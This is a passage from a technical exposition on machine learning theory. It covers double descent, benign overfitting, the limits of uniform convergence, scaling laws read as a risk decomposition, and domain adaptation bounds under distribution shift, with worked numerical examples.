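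Double descent is older than deep learning. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989 and reproduces it with a linear model. Researchers also disagree about what the horizontal axis of the graph should measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Curth and colleagues in which several of the curves become U-shaped when plotted against an effective number of parameters instead of the raw count, although that analysis does not cover deep networks. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* adds that test error can fall while variance is still rising, so researchers need to measure bias and variance separately.

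The U-shaped curve may still apply to networks too small to fit their training data. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting all of ImageNet could take about a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it at the time had.

### How a linear rule can fit noise harmlessly

Fitting noisy labels exactly can do very little damage to predictions, a phenomenon that statisticians call benign overfitting. Linear regression provides an example. Suppose that y = x + noise, where x and the noise each have variance 1, and that the loss is the squared error, so the Bayes risk is 1. The learner has 100 examples, each with x and 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.001, and returns the minimum-norm linear rule that fits all 100 exactly.

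For each example, the squares of the irrelevant features add up to about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. Because there are so many of these features, their values in two different examples are almost uncorrelated. Each example therefore has a direction nearly its own, along which the rule can adjust its weights to fit that example's noise with almost no effect on its predictions for the others. Fitting an error r this way takes weights whose squares add up to about r²/10, so fitting 100 errors whose squares average 1 takes a total of about 10.

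The irrelevant features of a new example are nearly orthogonal to every stored direction, so the stored noise adds only about 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the risk. Minimising the norm also shrinks the weight on x from 1 to about 100/(100 + 10) ≈ 0.91, which adds about 0.008, and noise in that weight adds another 0.008. The total risk is about 1.03, even though the training error is zero.

The generalisation gap in this example is 1.03, while the estimation error is only 0.03. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this happens whenever a rule fits noisy data perfectly, because its gap cannot be smaller than the Bayes risk, no matter how much data there is. A bound on the gap is therefore a poor way to show that such a rule has a low estimation error.

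The noise is harmless only under certain conditions:

- The irrelevant features must greatly outnumber the examples. If p normally distributed features have to fit the noise of 100 examples on their own, they add 100/(p − 101) to the risk on average. This is 0.01 for p = 10,000 but 11 for p = 110, because the private directions then overlap and the rule needs large weights that cancel one another. This is the peak in double descent.
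- Their total variance must be small compared with the sample size. If each irrelevant feature had variance 1 instead of 0.001, the minimum-norm rule would use them to store the signal as well. The weight on x would drop to about 0.01 and the risk would rise to about 2, the same as always predicting zero.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020) prove general versions of these conditions in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*. Later work by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, describes the learned function as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to neural networks. Some very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, but networks generally learn their features, whereas the linear models in these results use fixed ones.

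### A case where uniform convergence cannot help

After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to make uniform convergence work by applying it to a smaller class of networks, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how such bounds change with the sample size m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly 5 or more. The bounds scaled better with m when training used larger batches.

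The growth came from the weights, which moved further from their starting values as the sample grew. A better measure of the weights might fix that, but Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that in some cases no choice of class gives a useful uniform-convergence bound. Even if the class contains only rules that the algorithm learns from samples of D, all with risk at most ε, the best uniform-convergence bound on the gap is at least 1 − ε.

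Their linear example resembles the regression above. A few features indicate the label, many more contain symmetric noise, and the learned rule stores the noise of every training example. Reversing the sign of the noise features throughout the sample, without changing the labels or the informative features, produces a sample exactly as probable as the original. But the stored noise now pushes each prediction away from the correct label and outweighs the signal, so the rule misclassifies every example in the reversed sample. On fresh examples, the stored noise has little effect and the rule is nearly always right.

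Every sample is the reversal of some other equally probable sample. So for nearly every sample, the rule learned from its reversal is also in the class, and this rule has risk at most ε but misclassifies every example in the sample. Such a sample is not representative, because the rule's training error exceeds its risk by at least 1 − ε. The learner never returns this rule on that sample, but a uniform convergence bound must hold for every rule in the class.

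This result is compatible with the fundamental theorem, under which uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class on every distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) stresses that uniform convergence may still fail to explain how one algorithm performs on one distribution. The original paper acknowledges a limit to its result: uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

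### A scaling law read as a decomposition

Large language models often have fewer parameters than training examples, so they need not be in the regime where a network fits everything. Such a model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the formula

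L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D, in this formula only, is the number of training tokens.

The three terms resemble the decomposition of risk. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, which is the Bayes risk for this loss. The term A/N^α is the approximation error, which is the loss above E of a perfectly trained network with N parameters. They attribute B/D^β to training for finitely many steps on a finite sample, so it combines estimation error with optimisation error.

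In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-examined the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, using data they reconstructed from a graph in the original paper. The published constants fitted these data poorly, and the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

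| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The correction changes how the predicted loss is divided among the three terms more than it changes the total. For Chinchilla, the original paper's main model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original constants give 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, and the corrected ones give 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 (both totals were computed before rounding the terms). The error due to limited data falls by half, and the supposed Bayes risk, E, rises by 0.13. E is an extrapolation to infinitely large models and datasets, so it would include any approximation error that did not vanish as N grew.

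The formula also differs from the classical account because B/D^β doesn't contain N, so limited data adds no more error to a larger model than to a smaller one. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, using linear models trained by a single pass of stochastic gradient descent on features whose variances decline as a power law. Up to constant factors, the avoidable error is then the sum of a term that falls as a power of the model size and a term that falls as a power of the sample size. There is also a variance term that grows with the number of parameters, but a single pass regularises the model enough to keep this term smaller than the other two.

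This supports reading the scaling law as a decomposition, but only in a setting much simpler than a language model. Zhao cautions that a scaling law may summarise empirical behaviour without fully explaining what causes it. The fitted terms are best read as estimates of how loss responds to N and D, since nobody has measured the approximation error or the Bayes risk of text separately.

### The dispute over simplicity

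When many rules fit the sample perfectly, we need to explain why training returns one that predicts well. Wilson argues that this requires no new theory of generalisation. A learner can keep a very rich H if it has a soft inductive bias, a preference for some rules over others that fit equally well. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers. With enough terms it can fit pure noise, but the fit is a straight line when the data lie on one, and it uses higher powers only when the data require them.

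He argues that neural networks have a similar bias towards rules with short descriptions, and that larger networks have a stronger one. A possible reason is that simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights. In support, he cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random until they found a network that fitted the data. These networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that the training algorithm is not the main source of the bias.

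Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that the formal part of his case is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length. It gives the bound already stated for rules written as strings of bits, slightly tightened by replacing |h| with |h|·ln 2. The bound therefore depends on the number of bits after compression rather than the number of parameters.

The bound distinguishes the two cases in the random-label experiment. Nearly every random labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe, so a rule that fits it must have a description about that long. The penalty then exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should. Rules with much shorter descriptions may fit the true labels. A rule of about 4,000 bits with zero training error would have a guaranteed error of at most 16.6%. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues (2022)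 obtained the same figure for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters. They used PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a distribution over good rules and can therefore need fewer bits.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the word "simplicity" has changed meaning. In classical theory, it describes a class of rules, and theorems connect the simplicity of a class to a small generalisation gap. Newer accounts use it for a single rule, such as one with small weights or a short description. The researchers know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to generalisation. In their view, low-norm bounds are not an exception, because they use the norm to define a class and then prove uniform convergence over it.

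Taken literally, this reply is too strong. Wilson's bound does give a guarantee for an individual trained network, assuming only that the data are i.i.d. But the proof works because there are at most 2^k descriptions of k bits, so the rules with short descriptions form a small class. The guarantee therefore comes from belonging to a small class fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that it does not come from any simplicity of the rule itself, since the code that assigns descriptions to rules can be chosen freely.

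Wilson's argument can't show that a rule which fits noisy labels comes close to the best possible rule. Suppose that a tenth of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random and a rule fits them all. Its description must record which labels were flipped, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. The description therefore grows in proportion to the sample, and the penalty never falls below about 0.40. A sharper version of the bound for zero training error lowers this to 0.28, still nearly three times the Bayes risk of 0.10. The bound does correctly get worse as labels get noisier. The proofs for linear regression can show that a rule which fits the noise is close to the best possible one, because they make assumptions about the distribution.

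A preference can also be wrong for the task. Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, construct a sequence of classes for which standard structural risk minimisation can fail. For any sample size, there is a distribution on which it returns, with high probability, a rule with risk 1/2. The good rules are in a class with too little weight for the method to select it. A different learner, which doesn't fix such weights in advance, succeeds on the same problem.

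Wilson's bound can thus certify a network after training, if the network fits its data and compresses well. The bound doesn't explain why networks trained on real data so often do both. Wilson's explanation is that real-world data also tend to have short descriptions, which is an empirical claim about the tasks people choose. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several defences of such a claim, including that people may collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who find that the simplicity bias of common networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

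## The decomposition when training and test distributions differ

Every result so far assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that we draw the training sample S from a source distribution P and use the learned rule on examples from a target distribution Q. ERM does not change, because it uses only S, but we now care about R_Q(h_S), the target risk of the rule it returns.

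### Kinds of shift

The probability of an example is the probability of its input times the probability of its label given that input, P(x)·P(y | x). Under covariate shift, only the first factor changes. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, train a classifier on patients at a hospital in Budapest to predict heart disease from age and cholesterol, then apply it to patients in Long Beach, California, whose age distribution is different. This is a covariate shift if people of the same age and cholesterol level have the same chance of heart disease in both cities.

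Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of diagnosing diseases from symptoms. If a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms, a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have it. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives a numerical example with one measurement. The measurement is normally distributed with variance 0.5, and its mean is 1.5 in class 1 and −1.5 in class 0. The share of class 1 rises from 50% in the source to 80% in the target. A measurement of 0 is equally likely in both classes, so the probability of class 1 given that measurement is 0.5 in the source and 0.8 in the target. The best cutoff between the classes moves from 0 to about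 −0.23.

The labelling rule P(y | x) can also change while the inputs stay the same. Many researchers call this concept shift. Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so the right translation of the same sentence can depend on where the reader lives.

Finally, the target may contain inputs outside the source's support, meaning inputs that never occur in the source. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the image, because its training set had no such pictures. If the labelling rule is the same, this is technically a covariate shift, but no source sample, however large, contains labels for such inputs.

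Moreno-Torres and colleagues found several incompatible definitions of covariate shift in the literature, including one under which P(y | x) changes. They proposed the definition given above, which later work such as *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) also uses. They also limited covariate shift to problems in which the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift to problems in which the label causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. Both factors can change at once, but they considered this case impossible to solve at the time.

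### An identity for the target risk

Let h*_P be a rule in H with the lowest source risk and h*_Q a rule in H with the lowest target risk. Adding and subtracting their target risks gives

R_Q(h_S) = B(Q) + [R_Q(h*_Q) − B(Q)] + [R_Q(h*_P) − R_Q(h*_Q)] + [R_Q(h_S) − R_Q(h*_P)].

The four terms are

- the Bayes risk on the target,
- the approximation error on the target,
- the mismatch error, which is the added target risk from using the rule that is best for the source,
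- the sampling term, which is the added target risk from having only a finite source sample.

If P and Q are the same, the mismatch error is zero and the identity reduces to the earlier one. If they differ, the mismatch error and the sampling term together make up the estimation error on the target.

The first three terms do not depend on the sample, so more source data can reduce only the sampling term. With more data, ERM approaches h*_P, which may not be the best rule in H for the test distribution. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a form of regularised least squares that covers both linear rules and much richer classes. As the sample grows, the learned function converges to the best approximation under the training inputs, which generally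 differs from the best one under the test inputs. Under covariate shift, the two coincide if H contains the true relation, so unweighted fitting can then be enough.

Even the sampling term may not vanish as the training set grows. More data brings the source risk of h_S close to that of h*_P, but it brings their target risks close only if rules that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target.

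Mismatch error can arise even when every target input also occurs in the source. In the earlier market with two bands of tasty fruit, the best single interval of softness runs from 0.2 to 0.9 and includes the gap between the bands, which holds only a tenth of the fruit. In a second market, the gap holds 40% of the fruit and each band holds 20%, but the chance that a papaya is tasty at each softness is the same. The interval from 0.2 to 0.9 has a risk of 0.42 in this market, while an interval that covers just one band has a risk of 0.26. The Bayes risk is 0.10, so the approximation error is 0.16 and the mismatch error is also 0.16.

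Calculating the mismatch error requires some knowledge of the target labels, so theorists often bound target risk using distances between the training and test distributions, as Feng and Tian (2024) do in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*.

### A line fitted to a curve

A small regression problem shows the size of each term. Suppose y = x² + noise, where the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and the loss is squared error. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. The labelling rule is the same for both, and both have Bayes risk σ². Let H be the class of straight lines.

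The line with the lowest source risk is x − 1/6. Its average squared distance from the curve on [0, 1] is

∫₀¹ (x² − x + 1/6)² dx = 1/180 ≈ 0.006,

so it fits the source almost perfectly. On [1, 2] the curve pulls away from it, and the average squared distance is 241/180 ≈ 1.34. The best line for the target is 3x − 13/6, whose error there is again 1/180. The target approximation error is therefore 1/180 and the mismatch error is 241/180 − 1/180 = 4/3, whether the learner has ten source examples or ten billion.

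A line can approximate the curve equally well on either interval, but the best line has slope 1 on one interval and slope 3 on the other, so the best line for one interval fits the other poorly.

The mismatch error depends strongly on how far the inputs move. If the target inputs are uniform on [a, a + 1], it equals a²(a² + 1/3). A move of 0.1 gives 0.003, which is less than the approximation error, but a move of 0.5 gives 0.15 and a move of 2 gives 17. For small moves the error grows with the square of the distance. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) similarly bounds the "mismatch bias" of a learner that weights two groups of people in proportions that differ from the target's. The bound is a constant times the square of the difference in proportions.

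Researchers use the same effect to build hard test cases. *TILT* (2026) uses a true relation with a cubic component and a local ripple so that a line fitted to source data extrapolates badly. The graph of the one-dimensional results leaves out plain ERM because its error is too large for the scale.

### Two parts of the gap between training and target error

The difference between a rule's training error and its target risk also splits in two:

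R_Q(h_S) − R̂(h_S) = [R_P(h_S) − R̂(h_S)] + [R_Q(h_S) − R_P(h_S)].

The first bracket is the ordinary generalisation gap, which comes from sampling and which we can measure with a held-out source set. The second bracket, the shift part, is the difference between the same rule's risks on the two distributions, and we cannot measure it from source examples alone.

For a line fitted to 1,000 source examples with σ² = 1, the expected training error is about 1.004, the source risk is about 1.008 and the target risk is about 2.35. Sampling accounts for 0.004 of the gap between training error and target risk, and the shift accounts for 1.345. As in the example of the papayas that stay green, no held-out source set, however large, would reveal the higher target risk.

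*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars with the help of images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

The shift part can be large even when the learner chose the best possible rule. In the covariate-shift example of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the probability of label 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.2)), so the best rule predicts 1 whenever x is positive. Source inputs cluster around −2 and 2, where the label is nearly certain, and target inputs cluster around −1 and 1, so more of them fall near zero. The best rule is the same on both distributions and its mismatch error is zero, but its risk rises from about 0.5% on the source to about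 6% on the target. The whole increase is in Bayes risk, so retraining the classifier in response to the drop in accuracy would not help.

### How sampling errors carry over to the target

Unlike estimation error on a single distribution, the sampling term can be negative. The best source line passes through the point (1/2, 1/3) with slope 1. Suppose an unusual sample leads the learner to a line through the same point with slope 1.2. This raises the source risk by 0.003 but lowers the target risk by 0.42, because a steeper line fits the target better. An equally unusual sample could lead to slope 0.8, which also raises the source risk by 0.003 but raises the target risk by 0.51.

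These gains and losses mostly cancel over many samples, but on average the two slopes still add 0.043 to the target risk, 13 times what they add to the source risk. This is because an error in slope moves the line further from its proper place the further x is from the middle of the source data, while an error in height moves it by the same amount everywhere. For least squares with n examples, noise in the height and noise in the slope each add about σ²/n to the source risk, for a total of 2σ²/n. On the target they add σ²/n and 13σ²/n, for a total of 14σ²/n.

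The general formula for this variance, to leading order in 1/n, is

tr(Σ_Q Σ_P⁻¹)·σ²/n.

Here Σ_P and Σ_Q are the matrices of average products of the features under P and Q. For lines, the features are 1 and x. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, write the trace as 1, plus a term that compares the spread of the target and source inputs, plus the squared distance between the two means divided by the source variance. In this example, the source and target inputs both have variance 1/12 and their means are 1 apart, so the trace is 1 + 1 + 12 = 14. The formula assumes that H contains the true relation. Lines do not fit the curve exactly, so the target error has a further term of roughly 0.25/n, which is small unless the noise is very weak.

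### Richer classes under shift

If H is enlarged to include quadratics, both distributions have the same best rule, x², so the approximation error and the mismatch error are both zero. However, the variance becomes 3σ²/n on the source and 255σ²/n on the target.

It rises so much because x² − x + 1/6, the part of x² that no line can reproduce on the source, has an average square of 1/180 on [0, 1] and 241/180 on [1, 2]. A line leaves this part out, which adds 241 times as much error on the target as on the source. A quadratic includes it with a noisy coefficient, which adds an error of σ²/n on the source and 241σ²/n on the target. Because both errors grow by the same factor, quadratics become better than lines on both distributions once n exceeds 180σ², but the difference in error between them is 241 times larger on the target.

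Source and target do not always agree in this way, so a learner that chooses between classes on held-out source data cannot always trust the choice on the target. For example, adding a cubic term increases the source risk by only σ²/n but the target risk by 5,629σ²/n. The table gives the expected risks to leading order, with σ² = 1 and the noise included.

| Class | Source, n = 100 | Target, n = 100 | Source, n = 1,000 | Target, n = 1,000 |
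|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1.026 | 2.48 | 1.008 | 2.35 |
| Quadratics | 1.030 | 3.55 | 1.003 | 1.26 |
| Cubics | 1.040 | 59.84 | 1.004 | 6.88 |

With 1,000 examples, cubics predict slightly better than lines on the source and far worse on the target. Cubics have lower source risk than lines once n exceeds 360σ², but lines have lower target risk until n reaches about 4,400σ². Between those sample sizes, choosing the class with the lower source risk would mean choosing the one with the higher target risk, even if source risk were measured perfectly. It is also hard to choose between cubics and quadratics using source data, since their source risks differ by only 0.001 at n = 1,000.

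How much a shift raises the target risk depends on more than the number of parameters. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane et al., 2024) studies the minimum-norm linear rule that fits noisy training data exactly. Its decomposition of the rule's target risk above the Bayes risk includes a bias term, a variance term, a cross-term and a fixed term for any difference between the true source and target weights. More source data cannot reduce the fixed term. Each feature's contribution to the variance term is proportional to the ratio of its target variance to its source variance.

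In the earlier regression with 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.001, the stored training noise added only 0.01 to the risk. If those features had variance 0.1 on the target, the same weights would add about 1, and the risk would nearly double from 1.03 to about 2. The overfitting would then be harmful on the target, even though the relation between x and y had not changed and the mismatch error was zero. If the irrelevant features were always zero on the target, the stored noise would add nothing, and the rule would do slightly better there than on the source. Mallinar and colleagues found both kinds of shift in experiments on real images, where blurring the test images was beneficial and adding noise to them was harmful.

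### When H contains every function

Letting H contain every function removes the approximation error on both distributions, but then the source no longer determines a single best rule. Any function that equals x² on [0, 1] has the lowest possible source risk, whatever its values on the rest of the line. Three such functions have very different errors on the target:

- x² everywhere has an error of 0.
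- x² up to 1 and the constant 1 afterwards has an error of 38/15 ≈ 2.5.
- x² up to 1 and 0 afterwards has an error of 6.2.

Since each of these functions can serve as h*_P, the mismatch error can be zero or arbitrarily large, depending on which one the learner returns. Even unlimited source data would not narrow this range. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) makes the general point that target prediction is not identifiable if the two distributions can differ arbitrarily and nothing else is known about them.

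In practice, the design of the learning algorithm determines its predictions where there are no training data. For example, the classification tree in *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (2023) estimates the probability of label 1 as 0 in any cell without training examples. A nearest-neighbour rule instead uses the label of the closest source input, which in the x² problem gives a value near 1 on all of [1, 2]. Neither default uses data from the region where it is applied, and which one gives the smaller error depends on the target.

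Under shift, the size of H therefore affects approximation error, estimation error, and how far the source-best and target-best rules agree. This agreement can first improve and then worsen as H grows. In the x² problem, no line matches the true relation, so the two intervals have different best lines. The class of quadratics contains the true relation, and the source data can determine all three coefficients, which fixes the curve everywhere. The class of all functions also contains the true relation, but the source data do not determine the function's values on [1, 2]. Gogolashvili and colleagues suggest that very large models can be robust to covariate shift because a richer class comes closer to containing the true relation. That explains the improvement from lines to quadratics, but a still richer class helps in this problem only if the learner also has some basis for continuing the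 curve correctly beyond x = 1.

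## Bounds on target error, and cases no learner can solve

A learner with no target labels cannot compute its mismatch error, but under some conditions it can still have a guarantee. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove the best-known one. For yes-or-no labels and the 0–1 loss, every rule h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

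The learner can estimate the source risk R_P(h) from labelled source examples. The HΔH-divergence d_HΔH(P, Q) depends only on the inputs, so the learner can estimate it from unlabelled examples from both distributions. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source risk and target risk that a single rule in H achieves. It depends on the target labels, which the learner does not have.

### Comparing inputs through pairs of rules

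The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one region of inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give two reasons against using it. It counts differences in regions that don't affect the errors of rules in H, and no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. If softness varies continuously, no two papayas match exactly, so a region containing only the softness values of the sampled target papayas includes all of them and none of the sampled source papayas. The two samples would look completely different even if all the fruit came from one market. The memorising learner had the same problem, because its rule also picked out individual papayas.

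The HΔH-divergence considers only regions where two rules in H disagree. Write P(h ≠ h′) for the probability that h and h′ give different labels to an input from P. Then

d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|.

Half the divergence is therefore the largest change in how often two rules in H disagree between source and target. Suppose H contains the rules that call a papaya tasty when its softness is below some cutoff. Two such rules disagree about papayas whose softness falls between their cutoffs, so the regions where they disagree are intervals of softness.

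### The proof

Let h° be a rule in H whose source and target risks add up to λ. If h mislabels a target example, then either h° mislabels it too or the two rules disagree about it. Hence

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h°) + Q(h ≠ h°).

By the definition of the divergence, the two rules disagree on the target at most ½·d_HΔH(P, Q) more often than on the source:

Q(h ≠ h°) ≤ P(h ≠ h°) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q).

Whenever the two rules disagree about a source example, one of them is wrong about it, so

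P(h ≠ h°) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h°).

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, because R_P(h°) + R_Q(h°) = λ. The proof does not assume covariate shift, so the labelling rule may differ between source and target, and λ accounts for the difference.

The bound can be loose. If P and Q are the same distribution, the divergence is zero but λ is twice the lowest risk in H, so the bound exceeds the true risk by λ. In the two markets where the best single interval of softness ran from 0.2 to 0.9, that interval had a source risk of 0.18 and a target risk of 0.42. No interval has risks that add up to less than 0.60, so λ = 0.60. Half the divergence is 0.30 if the fruit is evenly spread within each band, within the gap and over the rest of the range. The bound on the interval's target risk is therefore 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.60 = 1.08, which is uninformative because risk cannot exceed 1.

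Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, object that the bound counts the errors of good rules up to three times. Their alternative uses the best source rule and the best target rule separately:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*_Q) + P(h ≠ h*_P) + P(h*_P ≠ h*_Q) + ½·d_HΔH(P, Q).

For the same markets, this bound is 0.26 + 0 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.96, which is below 1 but too large to be much use. Neither bound is always smaller than the other. Mansour and colleagues extend the divergence to other losses by replacing the probability of disagreement with the expected loss between two rules' predictions. This requires some limit on the predictions. For the straight lines fitted to x² in the previous section, the distance would be infinite, because two lines can differ by any amount.

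### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate the divergence, label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. If the best available classifier mistakes a share e_P of the source inputs for target inputs and a share e_Q of the target inputs for source inputs, the estimate of half the divergence is

1 − (e_P + e_Q).

A classifier that guesses at random has e_P + e_Q = 1, which gives an estimate of zero. One that errs on 5% of each sample gives an estimate of 0.90.

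The estimate comes from finite samples, so the bound needs a further term. With m′ unlabelled examples from each distribution, and with probability at least 1 − δ, that term is

4·√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′),

where d is the VC dimension of H. The 2 in front of d appears because the regions come from pairs of rules. If single rules can label a set of points in N ways, pairs can mark out at most N² regions. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.57 with 10,000 examples from each distribution and about 0.07 with a million. (The constant is generous: the lemma from which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derive it supports half of these values.)

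The estimate also depends on which regions the classifier can mark out. Suppose that source fruit has medium softness, while half the target fruit is firmer and the other half is softer. A single cutoff can separate only one half of the target fruit from the source, so the best classifier in H gives an estimate of 0.5 for half the divergence. An interval between two cutoffs can contain all the source fruit and none of the target fruit, so the true value is 1. Searching this larger set of regions is hard. Even for linear rules, finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners settle for a reasonably good one. A classifier that misses the best region underestimates the divergence, and an underestimate can't support a guarantee.

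### How a richer class changes the bound

Enlarging H can lower λ, because a richer class may contain a rule that works on both distributions. It can also raise the divergence, because more pairs of rules mean more regions in which the distributions might differ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe the two extremes in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). If H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the divergence is zero for any two distributions. If H contains every rule, half the divergence equals the total variation distance.

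In some problems an intermediate class is best. Suppose source softness is uniform from 0 to 1, and fruit is tasty if its softness is below 0.5 and bad otherwise. The range is split into 100 strips of equal width. Target fruit has the same labels but occupies only every other strip, at twice the density.

| Class H | Lowest source risk | Half the divergence | λ | Bound for the best source rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
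| Two constant rules | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Cutoff rules | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| All rules | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Cutoff rules can express the true labels but cannot separate one strip from the next. Replacing them with the class of all rules does not reduce λ, and it raises half the divergence from 0.01 to 0.50. In this example the increase only loosens the bound, because any rule that is right about all source fruit is also right about the target fruit. In the earlier x² problem, the target inputs lay outside the source's support, so enlarging the class could raise the target error itself.

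Input features that are irrelevant to the label can similarly inflate the divergence by making the source and target easy to tell apart.

### Mixing in some target labels

Sometimes the learner has a few labelled target examples as well. Suppose that a share β of its m labelled examples come from the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues study a learner that minimises

α·(training error on target examples) + (1 − α)·(training error on source examples).

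The weight α can differ from β, so a small target sample can count for more than its size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the learned rule's target risk above the lowest in H is

√(d/m)·√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) + (1 − α)·A, where A = ½·d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The first part is sampling error, which is smallest at α = β, where every example has the same weight. The second part is the error added by training on data from the wrong distribution, and it is zero at α = 1, where the learner uses no source data.

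The bound implies that source data can stop being useful once there are enough target examples. Starting from α = 1, each small shift of weight to the source lowers the sampling part at a rate of √(d/m_T), where m_T is the number of target examples, and raises the other part at a rate of A. If m_T is at least d/A², shifting weight to the source never lowers the bound, even with unlimited source data. For d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values chosen to resemble the experiment below, this threshold is about 3,130 target examples. With fewer than that, using the source lowers the bound, but only if there are enough source examples to noticeably reduce the sampling error.

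The experiment used Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as the sources. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive. Each product type had 1,600 labelled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled ones. Linear classifiers learned to predict sentiment from the frequencies of common words and word pairs. To estimate each source's distance from the target, the researchers trained another linear classifier to distinguish that source's reviews from clothing reviews.

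The results matched the shape of the bound. Sources that were easier to tell apart from clothing reviews led to higher target error. As α varied, test error followed a roughly convex curve like the bound's, and the α that minimised the bound also gave a low test error. The best α was higher with more target examples.

The bound's numerical values were useless, as the paper acknowledges. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of guessing. The calculation also left out the term for estimating the divergence, on the grounds that the unlabelled samples were large. But with a VC dimension of 1,601 and 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind, the theorem's formula puts that term at about 9.7. The researchers also assumed that λ was negligible, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. That reason comes from knowledge of language,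 not from the unlabelled data. The experiment therefore supports using the bound to choose a source and decide how heavily to weight it, but not to guarantee accuracy.

### Small divergence is not enough

If the divergence and λ are both small, ERM on source data is enough to learn the target well. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift cannot replace either condition for any learner that has labelled source examples but only unlabelled target ones.

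In one of their examples, 2k softness readings in a row are assigned alternately to the target market and the source market, starting with the target. Each market's k readings are equally common. All the source fruit is bad and all the target fruit is tasty. H again contains the rules that call a papaya tasty when its softness is below some cutoff.

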